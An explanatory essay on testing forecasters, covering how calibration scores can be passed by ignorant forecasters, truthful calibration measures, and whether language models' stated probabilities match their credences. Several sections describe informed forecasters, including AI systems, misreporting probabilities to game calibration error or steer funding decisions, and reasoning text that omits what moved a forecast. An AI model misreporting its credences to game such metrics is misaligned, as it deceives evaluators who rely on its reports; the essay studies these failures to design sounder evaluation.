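A good calibration score can mislead an evaluator, because a forecaster that knows nothing about the subject can earn one, and a forecaster that knows the right probabilities can often improve its score by reporting different ones.

### Passing the test in ignorance

In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid studied calibration as a test for weather forecasters. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) quotes his definition, under which a forecaster passes if their reports are calibrated over an endless run of days. Dawid showed that a forecaster who reports the true probabilities will pass, whatever process produces the weather.

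An ignorant forecaster can pass too. Reporting the base rate every day would work, but the forecaster may not know it, and it may change. A fixed rule for choosing forecasts can also fail if an opponent knows the rule and controls the weather. The opponent makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise. Every forecast is then at least 50 percentage points from the outcome, and the ECE is at least 0.5.

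Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra found that the forecaster can defeat this opponent by picking each forecast partly at random, because the opponent has to settle the day's weather without seeing the pick. Their algorithm becomes calibrated on every possible sequence of wet and dry days without using any meteorology. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that editors repeatedly turned the paper down without review because such a claim "cannot be true". Foster and Vohra had written it up by 1991, but it didn't appear in a journal until 1998.

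The randomising can be simple. Suppose the forecaster uses only multiples of 10% and keeps an account of rainy days for each. It has said 40% on ten days, and six were rainy, two too many. It has said 50% on another ten days, and four were rainy, one too few. For the next day it says 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3, so the account with the smaller imbalance gets the larger weight. If it rains, forecasting 40% makes that account worse and forecasting 50% makes that one better. If it stays dry, the effects are reversed. With these weights, harm and benefit nearly cancel in both cases, so the opponent cannot keep pushing the accounts out of balance. The forecaster can always find an account in balance or a neighbouring pair like this one, because 0% can never have too little rain and 100% can never have too much.

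Hart's own proof is less direct but explains more. Say the forecaster wants an expected calibration error of at most 0.1, and uses only the ten forecasts 5%, 15%, and so on up to 95%. If it knew the opponent's strategy, it could work out the chance of rain each day and report the nearest of the ten. Rounding would add at most 0.05 to the error, and after 1,000 days luck would add at most another 0.05 on average. So the forecaster can meet its target against any strategy it knows. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, if a player in a finite two-player game with randomisation can secure a certain payoff whenever it knows the other's strategy, it can also do so without knowing it. There must therefore be a single randomised way of forecasting that keeps the expected error at 0.1 or less against every opponent. In general, N³ days are enough for an expected error of 1/N, so 8,000 days are enough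 for 0.05.

### Sandroni's theorem

*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) extends the minimax argument beyond calibration tests to any test that compares forecasts with outcomes. Suppose the test reaches a verdict after a finite number of rounds, and a forecaster who reports the true probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever process generates the outcomes. Then some randomised strategy passes with probability at least 1 − ε on every sequence of outcomes, and a forecaster can use it without knowing anything about the process.

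We can treat the test as a game in which the forecaster tries to pass and nature tries to make it fail. A forecaster who knew nature's strategy could report the true probabilities and pass with probability 1 − ε, because the test is fair to every possible expert. The minimax theorem then implies that a forecaster who doesn't know nature's strategy can do as well.

*Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) gives a small example of a test that a forecaster who knows nothing can pass almost every time. The evaluator compares the forecaster with a benchmark, such as the theory that ten outcomes are independent fair coin flips, which gives each of the 1,024 possible sequences the same probability. The forecaster passes if it gave the sequence that occurs a higher probability than the benchmark did. A forecaster who knows nothing can pick one sequence at random, give it zero probability, and divide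 the probability equally among the rest. Each of the other 1,023 sequences then has a probability of 1/1,023, slightly above the benchmark's 1/1,024. The forecaster fails only if the sequence it ruled out occurs, so it passes 99.9% of the time.

Waiting longer does not help the evaluator. *Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) extended the result to tests that use an infinite record of round-by-round forecasts. The exceptions are tests that cannot be constructed without the axiom of choice.

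Knowledge still improves a forecaster's Brier score. In the earlier example of drugs with a 90% or a 10% chance of success, the forecaster who always says 50% passes the calibration test, but its Brier score is 0.25 and the expert's is 0.09. A pass mark of 0.2 would separate the two, but it would also fail an honest expert who is asked about coin flips and scores 0.25. Such a test is not fair to every expert, so the theorem does not apply to it. The theorem rules out a pass mark that works for every subject, however predictable. To tell knowledge from ignorance, evaluators have to give up at least one of the theorem's assumptions.

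### Comparing forecasters

One solution is to test several forecasters together. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) checks each forecaster's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts. Suppose one forecaster often gives a 40% chance that unemployment will rise when another gives 30%. Unemployment cannot rise in both 40% and 30% of those months, so at least one of them must fail. The forecaster who always says 50% about the drugs fails when tested alongside the expert, because the drugs succeed 90% of the time when the expert says 90% and 10% of the time when the expert says 10%.

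Feinberg and Stewart prove that a true expert passes with probability one whatever the other forecasters do. When a true expert is present, an ignorant forecaster fails for all but a topologically small set of processes, but that set can still contain the processes an evaluator thinks most likely.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, show that a simple test can identify which of two forecasters is informed, to any desired precision, within a fixed time. The test may not separate them if the uninformed forecaster's reports stay close to the expert's. Al-Najjar and Weinstein also explain why comparing forecasters helps. If a process first draws a probability of 90% or 10% at random and then draws the outcome with that probability, a lone forecaster can't distinguish it from a coin flip, and 50% is a correct forecast. That forecast is poor only when someone else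 knows which probability was drawn.

Testing forecasters against each other requires a suitable second forecaster. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, rank two forecasters by the probability each gave to the whole sequence of outcomes, and prove that this is essentially the only ranking that satisfies a few natural conditions. They point out that it can favour a forecaster who is wrong. If one forecaster gives a fair coin a 60% chance of heads on each flip and the other gives it 10%, then after 20 flips with 10 heads the ranking favours the first by about 18,000 to 1. Using two copies of one AI system doesn't help either. If they always give the same report, Feinberg and Stewart's test becomes the ordinary calibration test, which both copies can pass without knowing anything about what they are forecasting.

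### Limits on computation

Sandroni proved that a strategy for passing exists, but following it might take more computing than is feasible. Fortnow and Vohra build a test around this. They read the sequence of outcomes as a code for a large number followed by its proposed prime factors. If the factors are correct, the forecaster fails unless it gave them a probability of at least ε. An expert rarely fails, because events with a true probability below ε rarely happen. But a forecaster who can pass on every sequence must give the correct factors of any number a probability of roughly ε or more. Someone could then factor the number by drawing guesses from the forecasts, which would take roughly 1/ε attempts. No known method factors large numbers quickly on ordinary computers.

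The construction is ingenious but of little use to the fund, since the results of drug trials don't encode factorisations. Chung, Lui and Pass (2013), in *Can theories be tested?*, also found that the protection disappears under the realistic restriction that an efficient algorithm generates the outcomes. An efficient but uninformed forecaster can then pass every efficient test that is fair to experts. An evaluator should not rely on limits in computing power to stop a capable AI system from gaming a test.

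### Giving up fairness to every expert

A more practical approach is to assume something about the subject. Suppose the fund knows that each of 100 drugs has either a 90% or a 10% chance of success, independently of the others. It accepts only those two reports, so a forecaster can't play safe by answering 50%. A forecaster passes if its reports give the actual results a higher likelihood than a constant forecast of 50% would. This requires favoring the actual outcome for at least 74 drugs. An expert who knows which chance each drug has is right on 90 on average and almost always passes. A forecaster that guesses at random is right on 50 on average and has less than one chance in a million of reaching 74.

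Pomatto's theorem gives the condition under which this works. It involves an observer who is unsure which of the permitted processes is true and forecasts by averaging over them. Experts are testable if and only if some such observer's averaged forecast is far enough from every permitted process. The best test then checks whether the forecaster gave the actual outcomes a higher probability than this observer did. In the example, the observer's average is 50% for every drug, which no permitted process matches.

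Other assumptions can serve the same purpose. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) assumes that the order of the outcomes carries no information. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2012) requires the expert to name a date by which it will have learned enough to give a sharp forecast. All these tests may reject a real expert if the assumption is false. If some drug in the fund's set has a 50% chance, an honest system cannot say so. An evaluator who knows less than the system is poorly equipped to judge which assumptions are safe.

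In *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, Stewart (2009) proposes a test in which the evaluator starts with its own beliefs about the process, updates them as outcomes arrive, and passes the forecaster only if the forecaster predicts better than the evaluator does. The test rejects some experts, but mainly when the evaluator would soon have learned the true probabilities alone, so the evaluator loses little by rejecting them.

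An evaluator can also ask for more than one forecast per round. According to *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008), a test that an ignorant forecaster cannot pass must use predictions about what would follow events that never happened. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs such a test, in which the forecaster submits a complete theory before any outcome is known, with a probability for every possible history. Few human experts could do that, but an evaluator could ask an AI system for forecasts based on invented histories. The test still offers limited protection, because for any finite list of processes, an ignorant forecaster can choose its theory at random in a way that will very probably pass if the true process is on the list.

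All these tests treat expertise as knowledge the forecaster already has. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) treats it as the ability to find things out, which fits an AI system that does hours of research before it answers. Suppose a drug's chance of success is either 75% or 25%. A contract pays an adviser $3.50 to name the less likely result, success or failure, and charges $8 if that result occurs. An adviser who thinks the two cases equally likely and can't learn more expects to be charged $4, which is more than the $3.50 payment, and so declines. An adviser who can run a pilot study that points to the right case three times in four expects to be charged only $3. If the study costs 25 cents, this adviser expects to gain 25 cents overall and accepts.

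The paper proves that, without learning, no contract that every expert would accept can deter an ignorant adviser, whatever the adviser believes. Even with learning, the contract doesn't deter every ignorant adviser. One who is convinced that the chance is 75% expects to pay only $2 and signs. For an AI system, the owner would presumably sign, and the owner's confidence in the system may be just as misplaced.

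### When the forecaster knows the truth

The evaluator often has good evidence that the system knows something, such as a long record of predictions more accurate than the base rate. The danger then is that the system knows the probabilities but reports different ones.

Suppose a forecaster faces 90 rounds. The first 30 outcomes are fair coin flips, the next 30 are certain to be 0, and the last 30 are certain to be 1. The forecaster knows these probabilities and learns each outcome before making its next report. An honest forecaster reports 50% in the first 30 rounds, 0% in the next 30, and 100% in the last 30. The flips happen to produce 17 ones instead of the expected 15, so the observed frequency for the 50% reports is 56.7%. This gap of 6.7 points affects a third of the forecasts, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is about 0.022.

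The forecaster can see this after round 30 and repair the record. In each of the next four rounds it says 50%, although it knows the outcome will be 0. It has now said 50% in 34 rounds, and the outcome was 1 in exactly 17 of them.

| Reports | ECE | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.022 | 0.083 |
| 50% on four certain zeros | 0 | 0.094 |

The forecaster achieves perfect calibration by reporting a 50% probability for four outcomes it is certain of. Each false report adds 0.25 to its total Brier score, where an honest one would add nothing, so the four together raise its average over 90 forecasts by about 0.011. If the flips had produced 13 ones, it would have done the same with four outcomes it knew would be ones. The example comes from *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026), which adapts it from earlier work. An honest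 forecaster's calibration error shrinks as the record gets longer, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of its length, but misreporting still improves the calibration score at any length.

Misreporting can improve a forecaster's score even if it submits all its reports before any outcome is known. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the true probabilities are all different and lie between one third and two thirds. If the evaluator computes the ECE separately for each reported value, each honest report is compared with a single outcome of 0 or 1, so the honest ECE is at least 1/3. A forecaster who says 50% every time gets an ECE close to zero. Grouping nearby reports into bins reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The paper proves that under all the calibration measures then known, a forecaster who replaces every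 report with the average of its reports never gets a worse score, whatever the outcomes. This holds for ECE because errors in opposite directions cancel when all the reports are in one group.

An informed forecaster can steer an evaluator's decisions while passing a calibration test. Suppose half of a set of drugs have a 90% chance of success and half have a 50% chance, and a fund pays for any trial with a forecast of at least 60%. Honest reports would get half the trials funded. A system that reports 70% for every drug gets all the trials funded and is still perfectly calibrated, since 70% of the drugs will succeed. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) shows that an expert can pass a long-run calibration test while merging cases and reporting their average, but not while misreporting the averages. In this example, merging worsens the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.21 but does not change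 the ECE.

### The search for a truthful calibration measure

A truthful calibration measure is a calibration error whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports its credences. A calibration measure should also go to zero for calibrated forecasters as the record grows (completeness) and stay above zero for miscalibrated ones (soundness). A measure that is always zero is truthful but fails soundness. The Brier score is also truthful, but it fails completeness because a forecaster that gives every fair coin flip a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated and still scores 0.25 after a million flips.

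Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) began the systematic search for truthful calibration measures in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*. They found that every existing measure that was complete and sound was far from truthful when forecasts are made in sequence. Their own measure scores only about half the rounds, chosen at random after the forecasting is over, so a forecaster who wants to cancel an old error doesn't know which rounds will count. On the chosen rounds, it computes a smoothed version of calibration error, which treats reports of 50% and 51% as nearly the same instead of putting them in separate groups.

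In the 90-round example, averaging over the possible selections gives the honest forecaster a total error of about 1.36 after its 17 ones. The four false reports lower this to about 1.15, a reduction of about 15%, whereas previously they removed the whole error. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that honest reporting always comes within a constant factor of the best possible score, which is an improvement but still leaves some reward for lying.

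Hartline and colleagues got rid of the reward completely for forecasts scored as a batch, where the forecaster submits every report before seeing any outcome and the outcomes are independent. Their measure splits the T forecasts into two bins at a random cut-off q, adds up the errors in each bin, squares the two totals, and averages over all values of q:

average over q of [(Σ (r − y) for r < q)² + (Σ (r − y) for r ≥ q)²] / T²

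Here r is a report, y is the outcome, and p is the true probability. The expected square of a bin's total error, Σ(r − y), is (Σ(r − p))² + Σp(1 − p). The first term comes from the forecaster's bias and is zero for honest reports, while the second comes from chance. The sum of the second term over both bins is the same however the reports divide the rounds between them, so the forecaster cannot reduce it by changing its reports.

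The usual squared binned calibration error divides by the size of each bin, which makes it possible to game. Each occupied bin adds random error to the score, so a forecaster can expect a better score if it puts its reports into fewer bins.

The 90 rounds show why the batch matters. If the forecaster must commit to its reports before the first flip, honest reports have an expected error of 30 × 0.25/90², or about 0.0009, and saying 50% on four certain zeros raises it to about 0.0014. If it can report after seeing the 17 ones, honest reports give an error of about 0.0005, and the same four false reports reduce it to zero.

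Gokul and colleagues proved that no calibration measure can be complete, sound and exactly truthful when forecasts are made in sequence. Suppose ten fair coin flips are followed by ten events that are certain to come up 1, and all ten flips come up 0, which happens about once in a thousand times. An honest forecaster says 50% for each flip and 100% for each certain event, so its record looks badly miscalibrated because none of its 50% forecasts came up 1. If it keeps saying 50% after the flips instead, exactly ten of its twenty 50% forecasts come up 1, and its record looks calibrated. With enough rounds, any measure that can tell calibrated records from miscalibrated ones must give the second record a better score. A forecaster that is honest except after a run of 0s like this therefore scores better on average than one that is always honest.

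That version of the argument assumes that the order of the rounds doesn't affect the score. To avoid this assumption, Gokul and colleagues start with a calibrated record and replace its rounds one at a time with rounds from a miscalibrated record. The expected error is higher at the end than at the start, so at least one replacement must have raised it. They then construct a case where the forecaster must choose at that round between an honest report that raises the error and a false report that doesn't.

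The opportunity to gain is rare, however, and the gain can be made exponentially small as the record grows. Gokul and colleagues use the measure

max(calibration error − τ, 0) + λ × Brier score,

where τ and λ both shrink towards zero. The threshold τ forgives the amount of error that luck would normally cause. An honest forecaster nearly always has a first term of zero, so it has almost nothing to gain from repairing its record.

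The squared-error term, λ × Brier score, has a different purpose, which is to keep the relative gain from lying small. Without it, a dishonest forecaster might reach an error of exactly zero while an honest one expects a tiny positive error, which is infinitely many times larger. With it, every forecaster's expected penalty is at least λ times the average of p(1 − p), because honest reports give the best expected Brier score. The possible gain from lying is negligible compared with this minimum. The term also slightly penalizes each lie. In the 90-round example, the four false reports add 0.011λ to the penalty, and they bring no benefit if the honest error of 0.022 is already within the threshold.

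The guarantee is strong only for long records. In one version, τ is one over the fourth root of the number of forecasts, which is about 0.03 for a million forecasts and 0.1 for 10,000. For 90 forecasts it would be 0.32, and the measure would miss errors that any evaluator would want to know about. The bound on the relative gain from lying is less than one part in a trillion for a million forecasts, but the same formula gives 44% for 10,000.

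A calibration measure's truthfulness can also conflict with its usefulness to people who act on the forecasts. Some measures guarantee that if the error is small, anyone who relies on the forecasts will do about as well as by using the base rate. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, prove that no complete measure with this guarantee can be truthful, even approximately. The conflict arises because some decisions flip at a threshold, where a tiny change in the forecast has a large effect. If the true probabilities contain a little random noise, so that they rarely fall exactly on a threshold, a measure that scores a random half of the rounds comes close to both providing the guarantee and being truthful.

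### What to reward

An evaluator who doesn't yet know whether a system has any relevant knowledge needs to check whether its forecasts beat the base rate or another forecaster. Sandroni's theorem matters much less once the evaluator knows the system is informed. The evaluator should then ask whether the system gets a better score by reporting what it knows, and it often doesn't when it is scored on calibration error.

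This is a strong reason not to use calibration error as a reward. Training a system to minimise ECE rewards it for moving its forecasts towards the average and, if it learns outcomes between forecasts, for telling small lies that improve its calibration record. A fund that buys whichever system has the lowest ECE creates the same incentive for developers, even if the fund doesn't train any systems itself.

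A truthful calibration measure would also not be a good reward on its own, because it rewards informative forecasts so little. Suppose each drug is equally likely to have a 90% or a 10% chance of success, and a system that knows which chance each drug has says 50% for all of them. Under Hartline and colleagues' measure, this raises the expected error by 0.16/T, where T is the number of forecasts. The increase is 0.0016 for 100 drugs and shrinks as more forecasts are made. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is 0.16 per forecast, however many there are.

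The evaluator should therefore base the reward on a proper scoring rule and use calibration error only as a diagnostic, to find out whether the system's 70% should be read as 60%. Where possible, it should also collect all the forecasts before any outcomes are known, so that the system can't skew later forecasts to repair its calibration record.

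## Whether a language model's stated probability is its credence

A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster a reason to report its credence, but this helps only if the forecaster has a credence to report. A language model computes a probability for every possible next word, passes thousands of numbers between its layers, and writes a percentage when someone asks for one. It isn't obvious which of these numbers, if any, is the model's credence.

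### What a credence would be

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe two views of credence. On the mentalist view, a credence is a real mental state that, together with the agent's desires, causes behaviour. On the behaviourist view, it is a number an observer infers from the agent's choices. For example, someone who will pay 60 cents but not 80 for a ticket that pays $1 if a drug works has a credence between 60% and 80% that it works. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who measure a model's confidence usually mean the mentalist kind, because they want models to be honest, and a model could be calibrated without being honest if it just imitated a calibrated person. Keeling and Street consider it plausible that language models have such mental states but find the evidence inconclusive.

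On either view, a credence should help explain what the system does, such as which answers it gives, which bets it accepts and when it looks for more evidence. It doesn't have to be accurate. Someone willing to risk $9 to win $1 on a fair coin landing heads has a credence of about 90% in heads, even though the probability is 50%.

### Three candidates

One candidate for a model's credence is the probability it gives to the answer tokens, the words or pieces of words that it produces one at a time. Suppose the fund asks whether a drug will beat placebo, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 50%, "No" 20%, "Probably" 20% and "Unsure" 10%. Its credence might be 50%, or 71% if only "Yes" and "No" count, or something else if "Probably" counts as part of a yes. Keeling and Street find no satisfactory rule for combining these numbers, and point out that rewording the question can change them.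 The probabilities also depend on the temperature, a setting that makes the model's choice of words more or less predictable. If "Yes" has 70% and "No" has 30% at a temperature of 1, "Yes" has 84% at a temperature of 0.5 and 60% at 2. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, as the least arbitrary choice.

A second candidate is the number the model states. The model draws its words at random from the token probabilities, so it may answer 70% now and 60% a minute later, and Keeling and Street conclude that a single answer cannot directly reveal a credence. Averaging many answers helps. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) asked one forecasting model each of 296 questions ten times at each of ten temperatures. Its average stated confidence stayed near 50% throughout, while agreement among its ten answers to a question,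 which researchers also use as a measure of confidence, fell as the temperature rose. At most temperatures only about 37% of the answers were right, so the stated confidence was too high.

Some evidence connects a model's stated confidence to its behaviour. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) cites a finding by Kumaran that stated confidence is a better predictor of whether a model will submit an answer or abstain than of whether the answer is right. The paper treats this as a defect. A behaviourist would take it as a reason to think that the stated number is close to the model's credence and that the credence is wrong.

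The third candidate comes from a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Training the probe doesn't change the model, so if the probe can predict whether an answer is right, the activations must contain information about the answer's correctness.

Researchers compared the first two candidates early on. Token probabilities were well calibrated after pretraining but, by several accounts, poorly calibrated after training on human feedback. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that asking models trained on human feedback for a number often halved the ECE. Since then, developers have taught models to reason at length before answering, so the answer tokens mostly repeat a decision the model has already made. Developers have also begun to train the stated number against outcomes.

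### Training on resolved outcomes

Turtel and colleagues train a model to forecast events that have already happened, without showing it the outcomes. One of their questions is whether the Trump administration would announce an end to its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 1, 2026. The model sees only news published up to a cutoff date of January 15. A separate system finds the outcome in later articles, without seeing the forecast. The model answers the question eight times, each time with separate reasoning and a final probability. A proper scoring rule scores each answer, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored above the average of the eight and less likely to produce answers like the others.

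Suppose a model gives four forecasts, and the score is the negative of the Brier score.

| Forecast | Score minus average, if the event happens | Score minus average, if it does not | Expected value if the true chance is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.34 | +0.26 | −0.10 |
| 40% | −0.06 | +0.14 | +0.02 |
| 60% | +0.14 | −0.06 | +0.06 |
| 80% | +0.26 | −0.34 | +0.02 |

Whichever way this question resolves, training reinforces one of the extreme forecasts most. The best forecast, 60%, comes out ahead only on average over many questions, so the training signal is very noisy. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) tested how much this matters with arithmetic problems whose answers were between 25 and 75. One version based the reward on the exact answer. Another treated the answer as a percentage chance, drew a yes or a no with that chance, and based the reward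 on the draw. One run of the second version gave results closer to training on exact answers, and another gave results closer to training that rewarded only the right format.

Levy proposes using prediction market prices as the training target, which removes most of the luck. But this teaches the model to reproduce the market's opinion, so it is a poor way to train a system that is supposed to know more than people do.

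A small change to the formula can remove the scoring rule's incentive for honest reporting. The original version of this training method, called GRPO, also divides each group's scores by their standard deviation. Suppose a model should report 80% and gives two forecasts, 75% and 85%. If the event happens, the 85% forecast scores 0.02 above the average Brier reward, and if it doesn't, it scores 0.08 below. These differences cancel on average when the chance is 80%, since 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.2 × 0.08, so training favours neither forecast. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both differences 1. The 85% forecast then gains 1 four times out of five and loses 1 the other time, so training pushes the model towards overconfidence.

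Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, prove a general version of this result for questions with any number of possible outcomes. They also trained the same model with and without the division. With the division, the model's probability scores got steadily worse, mainly because its calibration worsened, while the share of questions on which the outcome it rated most likely occurred stayed about the same. An evaluator who tracked only right and wrong answers would have missed the problem. Turtel and colleagues leave the division out for this reason.

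### Rewards for right answers

Much of the training that teaches models to reason uses a simpler reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model is choosing between three answers with chances of 40%, 35% and 25% of being right. If it gave each answer with a probability equal to that answer's chance of being right, it would be right 0.4² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 34.5% of the time, compared with 40% if it always gave the first answer. Training therefore pushes the token probability of the first answer towards 100%, although its chance of being right is still 40%. A wrong guess also scores no worse than an admission of ignorance, and any confidence that the model states has no effect on the reward.

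Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose a method called RLCR, which makes the model state a confidence q with its answer and subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer's chance of being right is p, the expected reward is p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p), which simplifies to p² − (q − p)². The model does best by stating q = p, and it then expects p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

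The first term of the reward is necessary because, under the Brier penalty alone, the model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. With both terms, the absurd answer earns 0, and an honest answer with a 60% chance of being correct, given with 60% confidence, earns 0.36 on average.

The log score doesn't work in place of the Brier penalty. An honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would score 0.6 + 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4, or about −0.07, while an absurd answer given a 0% chance would score 0. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded proper scoring rule avoids this problem if the reward for a right answer is large enough. The log score is safe in Turtel and colleagues' training because the model only assigns a probability to an event that someone else chose.

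Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions from which they had sometimes removed the paragraphs needed for the answer. RLCR reduced the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 compared with the right-or-wrong reward, while accuracy was 62.1% instead of 63.0%. Their results also compare all three candidates for a credence:

| Source of the confidence | How often a right answer ranks above a wrong one | ECE | ECE on six other sets of questions |
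|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward, stated number | 50% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, answer tokens | 72% | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, probe | 55% | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| RLCR, stated number | 69% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

After training with the right-or-wrong reward, the model's stated confidence ranked answers no better than chance. The token probabilities ranked them best but were far too high. The probe was fairly well calibrated on questions that resembled its training data, but did little better than the other two on other questions. The stated confidence became useful only after training that rewarded the model for stating it accurately.

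### Five proper rules, five forecasters

Turtel and colleagues, including Tetlock and the forecasting researcher Ville Satopää, compared five strictly proper reward rules in the August 2026 study mentioned earlier. They trained a separate version of one open model, GPT-OSS-120B, with each rule on the same 7,076 questions, then had each version make five forecasts on each of the 965 test questions.

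| Rule used as reward | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.110 | 0.186 |
| Log | 0.043 | 0.165 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.045 | 0.168 |
| Spherical | 0.054 | 0.168 |
| Brier | 0.057 | 0.165 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.095 | 0.173 |

The two beta rules belong to a family that lets the designer choose which probabilities matter most. Beta(2,8) emphasises low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) emphasises those near 50%.

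Every rule in the table rewards an honest report most, but they differ in how strongly they correct a dishonest or mistaken one. If the right probability is p and the model reports r, the expected reward rises as r moves towards p, at a rate of

w(r) × (p − r).

The rate is zero at r = p for every rule, so they share an optimum. The weight w(r) is constant for the Brier score, 1/(r(1 − r)) for the log score, and proportional to r⁷(1 − r)⁷ for Beta(8,8). At a report of 10%, the weight is 2.8 times its value at 50% for the log score, but less than a thousandth of its value at 50% for Beta(8,8). Training with Beta(8,8) therefore does almost nothing to correct a report of 10% to 5%. Only 27% of the events in the training questions happened, so many of the right forecasts were low, and this weak correction probably explains much of the Beta(8,8) version's poor ECE. With unlimited training, all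 five versions might converge to the same forecasts, but they were trained for only 200 steps.

The smaller differences are less certain. Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times for two of the rules, and the ECE ranged from 0.031 to 0.063 with the log score and from 0.059 to 0.073 with the Brier score. The log score probably does produce better calibration here, but the ranges overlap, so a single run might not show its advantage. The versions also used different amounts of computing power, since their answers ranged from about 360 tokens with the spherical score to about 2,700 with Beta(8,8). Three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary software built the question set. They therefore have a stake in showing that such training works, but no obvious stake in which rule performs best.

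Turtel and colleagues also estimate where the improvements came from. With the log score, lower systematic bias accounted for a drop of about 6% in the Brier score, lower random noise for 2.6%, and better use of information for 1.3%. With the Brier score, bias again contributed about 6%, but information contributed 3.7% and noise only 0.4%. In both cases, most of the gain came from correcting forecasts that were generally too high or too low.

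These results make it harder to treat the stated number as a simple readout of a fixed credence. The five versions began as the same model, were given the same news and had the same incentive to be honest, yet they state different probabilities. Training may have changed what the model believes about the events, or only how it turns a belief into a number, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

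### What a probe finds

In July 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire and the forecasting company Eternis published a study by Sarfati and colleagues of the internal activations of a forecasting model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B. The model answers open questions, such as which court will hold a certain hearing, and states the probability that its answer is right. Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether each answer was right, using the model's activations as it worked through tens of thousands of resolved questions. They then tested the probe on 302 new questions, with ten answers to each.

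The probe's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.044, against 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. When the stated confidence was 93%, the model was right 70% of the time, and when it was 75%, the model was right 44% of the time. In two larger models with no special training in forecasting, stated confidence had higher ECEs of 0.287 and 0.255, while probes had ECEs of 0.054 and 0.102, respectively.

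Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the model's written reasoning reveals what moved its forecast. They removed one news article at a time from the prompt and compared the new answers with the originals. In 460 cases the stated probability moved by more than 5 percentage points, and in 107 of these (23%) the reasoning text changed no more than it normally does between two attempts at the same question. The model disclosed the influence of false evidence much more often. When the researchers inserted a misleading article, the model usually accepted and cited it, and it followed the article without mentioning it in only 12 of 489 questions.

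The 23% may be too high. Each probability in the comparison is an average of three answers. If single answers to the same question vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, two such averages will differ by more than 5 points about half the time, even if the prompt doesn't change. Some of the 107 cases may therefore be chance variation, with no effect of the prompt that could have appeared in the reasoning. The measure of change in the text is also crude, since it compares words and characters instead of arguments.

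Another experiment gives a better reason not to rely on the written reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues made a larger model in the same family answer immediately, without reasoning. It stated almost the same confidence as it had with reasoning, and on 67% of the test questions it gave the answer it most often gave after reasoning. The written explanation may therefore have had little influence on the 70%.

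### Whether the model knew and did not say

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the forecaster's overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, reach a similar conclusion about three families of small models. If they are right, the model's credence is close to the probe's number, and the model misreports it when it states a probability.

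The researchers fitted the probe to outcomes, which undermines this inference. Suppose a model answers questions about drugs and elections and always states 75%, but is right 60% of the time about drugs and 30% of the time about elections. Its activations must distinguish the two subjects, or it couldn't answer the questions. A probe trained on its results will learn to output 60% for drugs and 30% for elections, and will be perfectly calibrated. The model may still not represent its poor accuracy on elections, because the probe gets only the subject from the activations and learns the success rates from its training data.

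The forecaster's results fit this explanation. If the probe had found knowledge missing from the model's stated confidence, it should have been better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given a right answer and a wrong one, the probe ranked the right one higher 75.6% of the time, and the stated confidence did so 75.8% of the time. The probe's advantage was in the scale of its numbers, and an evaluator with the same outcome data could probably have gained most of it by reading a stated 93% as 70% and a stated 75% as 44%. Sarfati and colleagues tried this kind of correction on mathematics problems, with a model already trained to state its confidence. The corrected confidence had a slightly better ECE than the probe, 0.125 against 0.143, although the probe ranked answers better.

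Better calibration can also come from outside the model that made the forecast. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, trained a language model with one billion parameters to correct the forecasts of larger ones. The smaller model receives only the question and the stated forecast, and is trained on outcomes and human predictions. Its corrected forecasts are generally better calibrated than the originals. This doesn't show that the larger model believed the corrected number, because the smaller one had no access to its internals. Better calibration from a probe is no stronger evidence of a hidden belief.

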